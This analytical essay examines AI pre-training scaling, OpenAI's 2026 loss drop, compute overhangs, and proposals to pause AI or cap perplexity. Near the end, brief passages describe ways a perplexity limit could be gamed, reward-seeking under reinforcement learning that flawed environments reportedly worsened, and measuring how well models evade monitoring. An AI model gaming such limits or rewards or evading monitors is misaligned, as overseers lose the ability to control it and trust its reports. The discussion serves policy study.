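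OpenAI may also have tried to scale up and failed. The LessWrong user gw writes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that it is basically common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years before Spud. If so, the stall resembles the one in optical fibre, where engineers kept working but needed several things to go right together.

GPT-4.5 helps to separate these explanations. OpenAI had already found enough text and chips to pre-train it, but chose to concentrate on a smaller model for GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were gaining ground. Josh You, an analyst there, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Better returns and commercial pressure therefore probably mattered more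 than shortages in the case of GPT-5. This is weaker evidence about why OpenAI did not go well beyond GPT-4.5, since chip shortages and engineering problems could have stopped it.

### How large a run was possible

Spare capacity can be estimated as the largest run a laboratory's computers could do, divided by the largest it has done. The LessWrong comment behind the figure for Mythos and Spud gives the steps for the first number. At the end of 2025, a leading AI company had computers drawing 1 to 2 gigawatts in total. Suppose it put 300 megawatts, or 15% to 30% of them, on one run. That is about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a compact number format. Chips in a large run typically reach about 40% of their peak speed, and three months is about 7.9 million seconds:

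200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it took about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI could have made a run 6.5 times as large at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would put its compute closer to 5 × 10²⁶ operations and make the largest possible run about 2.6 times as large. A reasonable range is therefore three to seven times the compute of GPT-4.5.

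Spending figures for 2024 suggest something similar. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. If OpenAI had devoted all its research compute to one run for three months, that run would have used about $1.25 billion of compute, 2.5 times as much as all those final runs combined.

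But these computers were already running experiments, generating training data and doing other research, some of which improved later models. A laboratory that moved them to one enormous training run would have given up that work, much as a car maker gives up fuel economy for power.

Anthropic may have had more room to scale up pre-training. Training a model with under 10²⁶ operations takes less than a thirteenth of the compute a 300-megawatt cluster can supply in three months. If McCandlish's description also fits Anthropic's largest run, the company reached the frontier in 2026 while it had the capacity to pre-train with more than ten times as much compute.

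### What the spare compute was worth

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what a larger run would achieve. Its exponents are α = 0.3478 for parameters and β = 0.3658 for tokens. When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the avoidable loss depends on total compute C as follows:

avoidable loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.178)

Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the avoidable loss to 66% of its previous value (10^(−0.178)). The table shows the results of the whole formula for three runs: one of GPT-4.5's estimated size, the largest possible at the end of 2025, and one of 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The last is expected in 2028, according to a comment on *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*.

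| Training compute | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 trillion | 23 trillion | 0.055 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 57 trillion | 0.040 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 217 trillion | 0.024 |

Using the spare capacity would have removed a bit over a quarter of the avoidable loss, or about 0.016. For comparison, Chinchilla's loss was 0.026 below Gopher's. The proportions are more useful than the absolute values, which are unreliable because DeepMind fitted the formula to models of at most 16 billion parameters and developers have changed their methods a great deal since.

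GPT-4.5 can be used to convert this into a benchmark gain. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists OpenAI models with their pre-training loss and their score on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both AECI and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
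| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, about 0.91, so comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 roughly shows the effect of ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a run 2.6 to 6.5 times the size of GPT-4.5's would have added about 4 to 8 points. If the two indices have similar scales, that gain equals 8 to 16 months of progress at the pace of models without reasoning, or 3 to 7 months at the faster pace of reasoning models.

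This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to make other improvements. But it leaves out the extra gain a better pre-trained model might get from reinforcement learning. Either way, the spare compute alone was worth months of progress rather than years.

The table also helps explain OpenAI's choice. With almost the same loss as GPT-4o, o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22, more than GPT-4.5 gained from a much larger pre-training run.

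### GPT-4.5 and the old trend

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as its compute predicted, although many people took the model as a sign that pre-training had stopped working. The paper estimated how scores rise with compute from the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. These models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in their scores. The paper then used this relationship to predict, starting from GPT-4's scores, how a model with ten times the compute would score.

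GPT-4.5 was therefore a normal result for pre-training, but it looked disappointing compared with reasoning models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did less well. It used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories.

### The sudden fall in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its pre-trained models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

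*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pre-training still works.

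Larger runs can explain only a small part of this fall. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. At that rate, the further drop of 0.116, from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76, would take 10^(0.116/0.034), or more than 2,000 times as much compute. The largest outside estimate for a 2026 model is only 6.5 times GPT-4.5's compute, which would lower the loss by about 0.028, less than a quarter of the drop. So OpenAI's gains in 2026 were far larger than the old relationship between compute and loss would give, and most of them must have come from something other than scale.

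Better training methods are the most likely source. gw reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the research that had piled up, and then used spare compute to scale up in a few steps. This explanation fits the timing, since Spud appeared around the break. If gw is right, what built up during the stall was mostly unused research and, to a lesser extent, spare chips.

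The choice of test may also explain some of the drop. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code could improve there without improving as much elsewhere. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents his company's loss curve and discusses several drawbacks of the measure. One drawback, oaoage reports, is that developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test. Each laboratory also uses its own test, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

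By AI Impacts' method, a drop of 0.116 equals about 5.3 years of progress at the 2022 to 2025 rate. OpenAI achieved it at most 21 months after GPT-4.5, about three and a half years sooner than expected at that rate. This is a large jump for AI but well below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. It is also hard to call it catch-up growth, because the slow 2022 to 2025 rate includes the stall. OpenAI has published only one earlier point, GPT-3.5, so nobody outside the company can tell what the trend was before the stall.

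### Loss fell faster than capabilities rose

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and broad capability measures did not speed up nearly as much. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, extended at 14 points a year, reaches about 165 at the start of September 2026 and 167 in early November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set the record between those dates, was almost exactly on this trend, with a score of 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

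Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The gap is about 7 points, or half a year of progress at the trend's pace. One model is weak evidence of a change, but the next one may also do well. 凤凰网 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower pre-training loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

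METR tentatively explains the mismatch at OpenAI by suggesting that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Pre-training loss does not measure this skill, which matters a great deal on tests where a model can reason at length. Models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

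Reinforcement learning could also explain some of Anthropic's recent progress. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have gotten the boost from reasoning a year later, in which case a return to pre-training contributed little to its acceleration.

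### Learning more from the same text

Developers had little reason to get more out of each token while they could still collect more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) notes that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by only 3% a year. The paper asks how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

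The models were trained on just 200 million tokens. With standard methods, repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes the models began to memorise it and did worse on new text. Making the models larger led to the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was largely a matter of settings. *Weight decay* pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. Developers had been using a value of 0.1 out of habit. The best value for the larger models turned out to be 3.2, more than 30 times as high. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned together, loss fell steadily as models grew:

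L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43, so Kim and colleagues tried to get below that limit by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. With enough models of 300 million parameters each, the projected loss fell to 3.34, and to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the text with less weight decay.

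Using larger models, and more of them together, gave the best result. Standard methods would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match it. A laboratory doesn't have to run all those models for every user. Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement at an eighth of the size.

These large gains from simple changes suggest that developers had left data efficiency well below what existing knowledge allowed. In the Chinchilla formula, 5.17 times as much text would lower the loss of a model like GPT-4.5 by about 0.012, almost as much as the spare compute would. Kim and colleagues project that the gains persist with more text, but DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 165,000 times as much text as they used. The 5.17 figure also assumes unlimited compute, and a laboratory that trains many copies of a huge model will run short of chips long before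 it reaches that figure.

Repeating text extends the supply of training data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that a model can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss of benefit. Four passes over V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would be 132 trillion, more than twice what the best possible run at the end of 2025 would have needed. The amount of text was therefore probably not the main limit on the size of runs up to 2026, though good text may have been scarcer than these totals suggest.

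A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 217 trillion tokens by the same formula. The LessWrong comment that forecasts such a run in 2028 estimates a 4.5-fold shortfall of text and questions how much of the extra compute's benefit would remain. Better data efficiency would be far more valuable then than it was in 2024.

### Spare capacity or diminishing returns

Pre-training has always had diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces loss by less. A developer who returns to pre-training after a long break faces the same scaling curve. GPT-4.5 fits this reading, since it improved about as much as the curve predicted but was too expensive for what it could do.

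The events of 2026 fit better with the view that laboratories had built up a reserve, mainly of better methods. OpenAI's loss fell about four times as much as a larger run could explain. Anthropic reached the frontier with models that mostly used less compute than GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Better methods lower the loss at every level of compute, so they make a restart more productive even though each further increase in compute still brings a smaller improvement.

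The next year should show whether OpenAI drew on a backlog of old ideas or found a faster way to produce new ones. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027. At the pace since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. If the backlog is exhausted and progress returns to its 2022 to 2025 rate, the same drop would take about three years.

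## Does a pause in AI store up a later jump?

OpenAI's pre-trained models improved suddenly in 2026 after several slow years, apparently because the company put a backlog of research to use. Critics of a pause in AI development fear that it would lead to a similar but larger jump. They argue that chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause, so AI models would improve suddenly as soon as it ended. People would then have less time to adapt to each new level of ability than if progress had been steady.

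### Spare chips, spare training compute and unused abilities

Writers call this stored progress an overhang, but they use the word for several different things. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for computers that exist before the software that could take advantage of them. If enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist when somebody develops the first one, many copies could follow almost at once.

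Language models already show a gap of this sort, because training takes far more chips than running the finished model. A reader of Zach Stein-Perlman's article for AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. If so, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. The gap grows with scale, since a model with three times as many parameters, trained on three times as much text, takes nine times as much compute to train but only about three times as much to run.

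The debate about pausing mostly concerns spare training compute. If a government caps the size of training runs while chips keep improving, laboratories could soon have the compute to train much larger models than the cap allows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that unused methods can pile up in the same way.

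An overhang can also consist of abilities that existing models have but the public has not yet seen. A company builds up this kind of overhang when it holds back a finished model, or when it hasn't yet built the tools to make full use of its model. A company that stops releasing models can still train them and keep learning how to build stronger ones. A cap on training has nearly the opposite effect, because companies can still find more uses for the models they have.

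### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

A 2019 experiment measured a hardware overhang in chess. To imitate the speed of older computers, the experimenter limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, could examine in each game. The experimenter then measured its playing strength at each speed in about 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs.

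In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. The chess program Stockfish 8 plays at about that level on 70 million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a desktop processor from 1994. With better software, an ordinary computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

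| Speed (millions of instructions per second) | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3,407 |
| 8,738 | 3,290 |
| 546 | 3,125 |
| 68 | 2,831 |
| 17 | 2,470 |
| 4 | 1,910 |

Good software can make up for slow hardware only to a point. The program loses 282 points when its speed is cut 256-fold, from 139,814 to 546, but it loses 921 points when its speed is cut further from 68 to 4, only about 16-fold.

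The experimenter gave the program one gigabyte of memory, far more than a normal computer had in 1994, so the result somewhat overstates how well the program would have played on a computer from that year. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network as modern AI systems do, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. Large neural networks may not run on very old machines.

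The experiment supports the idea that hardware can have spare capacity that only better software can use, but it is much weaker evidence that a cap would be followed by a jump. Nobody had forbidden chess programmers to use faster computers, and they found the better methods gradually, over about two decades. Stockfish 8 needs about one-thirtieth of the computing that programs from around 2000 needed for the same strength, an improvement of roughly 24% a year. The experiment also shows that the computers of 1994 had a lot of unused potential, but not how much today's computers have.

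### What the argument against pausing assumes

A pause backfires only if four conditions all hold. Chips and methods must keep improving during the pause, developers must be able to use those improvements quickly afterwards, and the pause must end abruptly. The late, rapid progress must also be so much worse than steady progress that the added harm outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

If each of these four steps has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 24%. They aren't independent, since a short pause, for example, would do little harm to investment and is also more likely to end on a fixed date. But the calculation shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts thinks an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but not the most likely result of a temporary pause.

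### Would chips and methods keep improving?

A complete ban on AI development would probably damage the inputs as well. Heninger argues that new technologies depend on hype, since investors pay for future success rather than present profits. Under a ban, investors would have reason to fear that this success may never come, even if the government called the ban temporary. Venture capital would leave quickly and might return quickly, while researchers would leave more slowly but be harder to win back once they had built careers elsewhere.

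Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress leads to more progress, because better models bring in money for the next training run, attract researchers, produce useful data and help with the research. A pause weakens all of these effects, so a developer that started again after three years would have less to work with than if it had never paused.

These objections are weaker against a cap on only the largest training runs, which is a more realistic policy. Companies could still sell their existing models and would need chips to run them. Researchers could keep looking for better methods on smaller models. Some companies might even invest more, because a cap on the leaders would give the others a chance to catch up.

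Chip makers also plan their factories years ahead, so a short pause might end before they cut back much. One side in the debate took the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that manufacturers invest cautiously even in a boom and would be more cautious still in a pause. The other side attributed the shortage to physical limits on how fast anyone can build chips. If buyers are already waiting for every chip, a modest fall in demand shortens the queue and leaves production about the same. That makes continued chip growth quite plausible during a pause of a year or two, but less so during a long one.

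### A three-year pause in numbers

Suppose a cap on training begins at the end of 2026 and lasts three years. If it has no effect on the inputs, the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's data. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, which Epoch AI calls an increase in software efficiency. At the pace Ho and colleagues found up to 2023, the compute needed halves every eight months. Over three years:

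capacity: 2.6³ ≈ 17.6

efficiency: 2^(36/8) ≈ 22.6

combined: 17.6 × 22.6 ≈ 398

Developers could therefore train a model with about 400 times as much *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips.

Now suppose that spending on AI chips falls by half when the cap begins and stays there. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was improving by about 30% a year, and that may continue. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips added in the past year make up about 62% of today's capacity. With half the spending and better chips, the next three years would add 40%, 52% and 68% of today's capacity, bringing the total to about 2.6 times today's level. Suppose also that research slows so much that the compute needed halves only every 16 months.

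| After three years | Inputs unaffected | Investment and research fall |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 17.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Efficiency of methods | 22.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Effective compute | 398 times | 12 times |
| Equivalent in normal progress | 3 years | 1.3 years |

The last row uses the normal growth of effective compute, about 7.4-fold a year (2.6 × 2.83). If investment falls, developers who used the whole reserve on the first day would still be 1.7 years behind where they would have been without the cap. Even if nothing falls, the reserve only returns them to the old trend.

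If chips improve 30% a year per dollar, the unaffected case also requires spending to double every year, because capacity grows 2.6-fold a year (2.6/1.3 = 2). By the third year of the cap, investors would have to spend eight times as much as before it began, even though the law prohibited the largest training runs. Strong demand for running existing models could justify some of that spending, but probably not all of it.

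A calculation from the 2023 debate reached a far higher total, about 32,000, by multiplying 64 for cheaper chips by 64 for better methods and 8 for bigger budgets. The 64 for chips was based on three new generations in three years, each four times better than the last. But the graphics chips used as the example, Nvidia's 3090 and 4090, came out two years apart, and a single comparison is a poor guide to the average. If chips improve by 30% a year and methods improve at Ho and colleagues' rate, the same calculation gives about 400.

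The efficiency estimate is the least certain number in the table. OpenAI's gains in 2026 were much faster than the rate up to 2023, and if they continued under a cap, the reserve would be larger. But Stein-Perlman notes that some new methods work, or become worth using, only at large scale. A cap would make those methods harder to find.

### How fast developers could use the reserve

A reserve is dangerous mainly if developers can use it within months. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if it had been trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute is almost all that matters, and a laboratory can catch up as soon as it has the chips. If it would have been much worse, the laboratory also needs knowledge gained only by training a series of models.

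Both matter to some degree. A team would do better on a run of 10²⁸ operations if it had finished one of 10²⁷ a year before. The GPT-4.5 run exposed faults that smaller runs had not, and a team returning after three years would be out of practice at this scale. The largest runs take about three months, not counting reinforcement learning or testing. A laboratory would probably need around a year to make full use of 17.6 times as many chips if its first run after the cap were a few times larger than its last, and the next several times larger again.

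Better methods could arrive sooner, because researchers can test many of them on small models during the cap. Larsen and colleagues expect that a company with a stock of unused methods could return very quickly to near the old trend. That fits what OpenAI seems to have done in 2026, though it had been free to do large runs all along.

Another objection to pausing is that a leading laboratory would lose its lead, which also depends on how quickly developers can catch up. If they can return to the trend at once, a laboratory that stops for a year loses little in the long run. If they have to resume from where they stopped, it loses a full year to its competitors, but there is no later jump to fear. A critic can therefore hold both objections only in a moderate form, in which laboratories recover part of the lost progress.

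### How a pause might end

A cap can lead to a later jump only if it ends. Heninger thinks governments would probably extend a temporary ban, because the coalition that passed it would still exist when it came up for renewal, and the AI companies opposing it would have less money and influence. Legislators also have more reason to pass new rules in response to a problem than to repeal old ones.

Still, Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap could end suddenly. It might have an expiry date, or a court might strike it down. A government might repeal it after a foreign rival made a shocking advance, as the Soviet Union did with its first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Companies could also evade it, for instance by moving abroad.

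Evading a pause gets easier as training methods improve. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. Many more organizations could afford such a run, and inspectors would find it harder to detect. A fixed limit on compute might not constrain some of the leading developers even now, since 凤凰网 reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

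A voluntary agreement among companies is more fragile than a law because any company can leave it. So far, companies have mostly paused on their own, and briefly. OpenAI says it halted training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

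Pauses as short as six weeks hardly affect investment, so the inputs keep improving, but little progress can build up in that time. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is less than the normal variation between models. A pause long enough to store several years of progress would also discourage investors and researchers.

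Governments can reduce the risk from a pause ending suddenly by raising a cap in steps. Suppose the pause has put AI three years behind its old trend, and regulators then allow progress at one and a half times the normal speed. Developers would gain half a year on the trend each year, so they would catch up gradually over six years rather than in a jump.

### Is late, fast progress worse?

Stein-Perlman compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by an instant jump to the same level. Most people who worry about AI safety would prefer steady progress, because it lets researchers study each generation of models before the next arrives and gives governments and auditors time to respond. Time with strong models may be more useful than time with weak ones, because researchers can see more clearly what dangerous systems will look like and can use the strong models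 in their work.

A real pause, though, would also change when very dangerous models arrive. Suppose that without a pause there would be two years between the first models that are really useful for safety research and the first very dangerous ones. Suppose also that a three-year pause comes just before those two years, and developers then make the same progress in one year. Researchers lose a year of work with the most useful models but gain three years with today's models, and the dangerous ones arrive two years later than they otherwise would.

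Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people can learn from today's models. If they can learn almost nothing more, losing the year is harmful. If weaker models are still useful for research, or if governments mainly need time to pass laws and improve security, the pause is better on balance. Larsen and colleagues take the second view, arguing that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good.

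The loss is also limited if AI would have gone from useful to dangerous quickly without a pause. If that transition would have taken six months, a jump can shorten it by at most six months. The loss could be large only if the transition would have been long and gradual, and developers could use up the reserve much faster than that. By the rough estimate above, developers would need about a year to use it up.

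### Why prohibition differs from neglect

Most stalls in earlier technologies came from neglect, whereas a cap is a prohibition. This affects how large a jump to expect, because companies probably expect little from an input they choose to neglect, while a cap can hold back the input they value most.

Suppose a laboratory could gain 10 points on some capability scale by spending another $100 million on reinforcement learning, but only 4 points by spending it on a larger pre-training run. The laboratory therefore neglects pre-training. As reinforcement learning improves, each further $100 million spent on it adds fewer points, and when the gain falls to 4, the laboratory starts spending on pre-training again. Capability doesn't jump at that point, because the laboratory was free to resume pre-training as soon as it was worthwhile.

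If the numbers were reversed and a law forbade larger pre-training runs, the laboratory would have to pass up the 10-point option and settle for 4. When the law ended, the first $100 million it spent on larger runs would bring 10 points, or more if methods had improved in the meantime. Its competitors would make the same move at the same time, and if the end date had been known in advance, they would all have had time to prepare.

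Neglect can still leave a large gain untapped when developers misjudge how useful an input is. For two years, they trained their models on too little data because of a mistaken scaling rule, and they made a one-off gain when DeepMind corrected it. But such a mistake lasts only until somebody notices it, while a law can restrict an input that everyone knows is valuable.

The gradual return of car horsepower is weak evidence that AI would return gradually after a cap, because car makers had never lost the option of selling more powerful cars. The naval treaty of 1922 is a closer comparison, since it held back ships that navies badly wanted, but its effect is hard to measure. Unlike neglect, a prohibition also scares off investors. Pent-up demand probably matters more than this loss of investment if the cap is on a single input, but the loss of investment could easily matter more if the whole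 field is banned.

### A limit on one measure

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something close to a cap on a single measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but argues for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to no limits at all. Altman says the limits can rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

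Their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. It is another way of expressing pre-training loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

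Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One such achievement, he suggests, could be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage and raises a practical problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a text has a total loss of 100, a model that splits it into 130 tokens has a loss per token of 0.77, and one that splits it into 180 has 0.56, even though both predict the text equally well. Auditors can avoid this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could set up such a test fairly easily.

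Cheating is harder to prevent. An extremely capable model could be made never to write the letter Z. It would then give Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Inspectors would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, or make legitimate changes to its training that also raise perplexity.

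A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute. It still binds when better methods get more out of the same compute, because those methods lower perplexity. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is exactly the right measure.

The same feature creates an overhang. Under a perplexity limit, a company can't use better pre-training methods in its frontier models, but it can keep discovering them. Larsen and colleagues worry that the company could then advance very quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit rose. Somebody could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, but would like it much more if it also limited research on pre-training methods.

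A series of limits would let companies use this reserve of methods only in stages. Suppose the first limit is a loss of 0.76 and the next is 0.72. When the first limit lifted, a company with enough unused methods to reach 0.65 could go only to 0.72. A company that abandoned the agreement would go straight to 0.65, so the limits make a sudden jump less likely only while every company keeps to them.

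### Where the effort would go instead

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he said that loss is easy to manipulate and that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also said a limit could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

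The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that pushing laboratories toward reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". In this stage, a model learns to do whatever earns a reward, which isn't always what its developers wanted. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. But the basic point is sound, because companies facing a limit on one input will spend more on the others.

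In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its underlying pre-trained model's perplexity. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The limit would therefore have left about 52% of the usual pace, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

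At 52%, a three-year limit would allow about 1.6 years' worth of progress and hold back about 1.4. Developers who then returned to the trend could therefore recover less than half as much progress as they could after a complete three-year halt. They might recover it quickly, though, because they could immediately apply three years of improvements in reinforcement learning to a better pre-trained model.

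The leading companies might make faster or slower progress under a limit than these open models did. They would move people and chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which should speed up their progress. But some open models learned by imitating stronger closed ones, and a limit on everyone would leave fewer stronger models to imitate. Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Such a system could probably build smarter AI even under a perplexity cap.

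Kaplan therefore proposes measuring not only loss but also what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants more attention to monitoring and to how much of the development work AI does.

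A limit based on overall capability would give companies less reason to shift toward reinforcement learning, because gains from any kind of training would count toward the limit. It would also hold back more progress, so companies would have more unused chips and methods when it was lifted.
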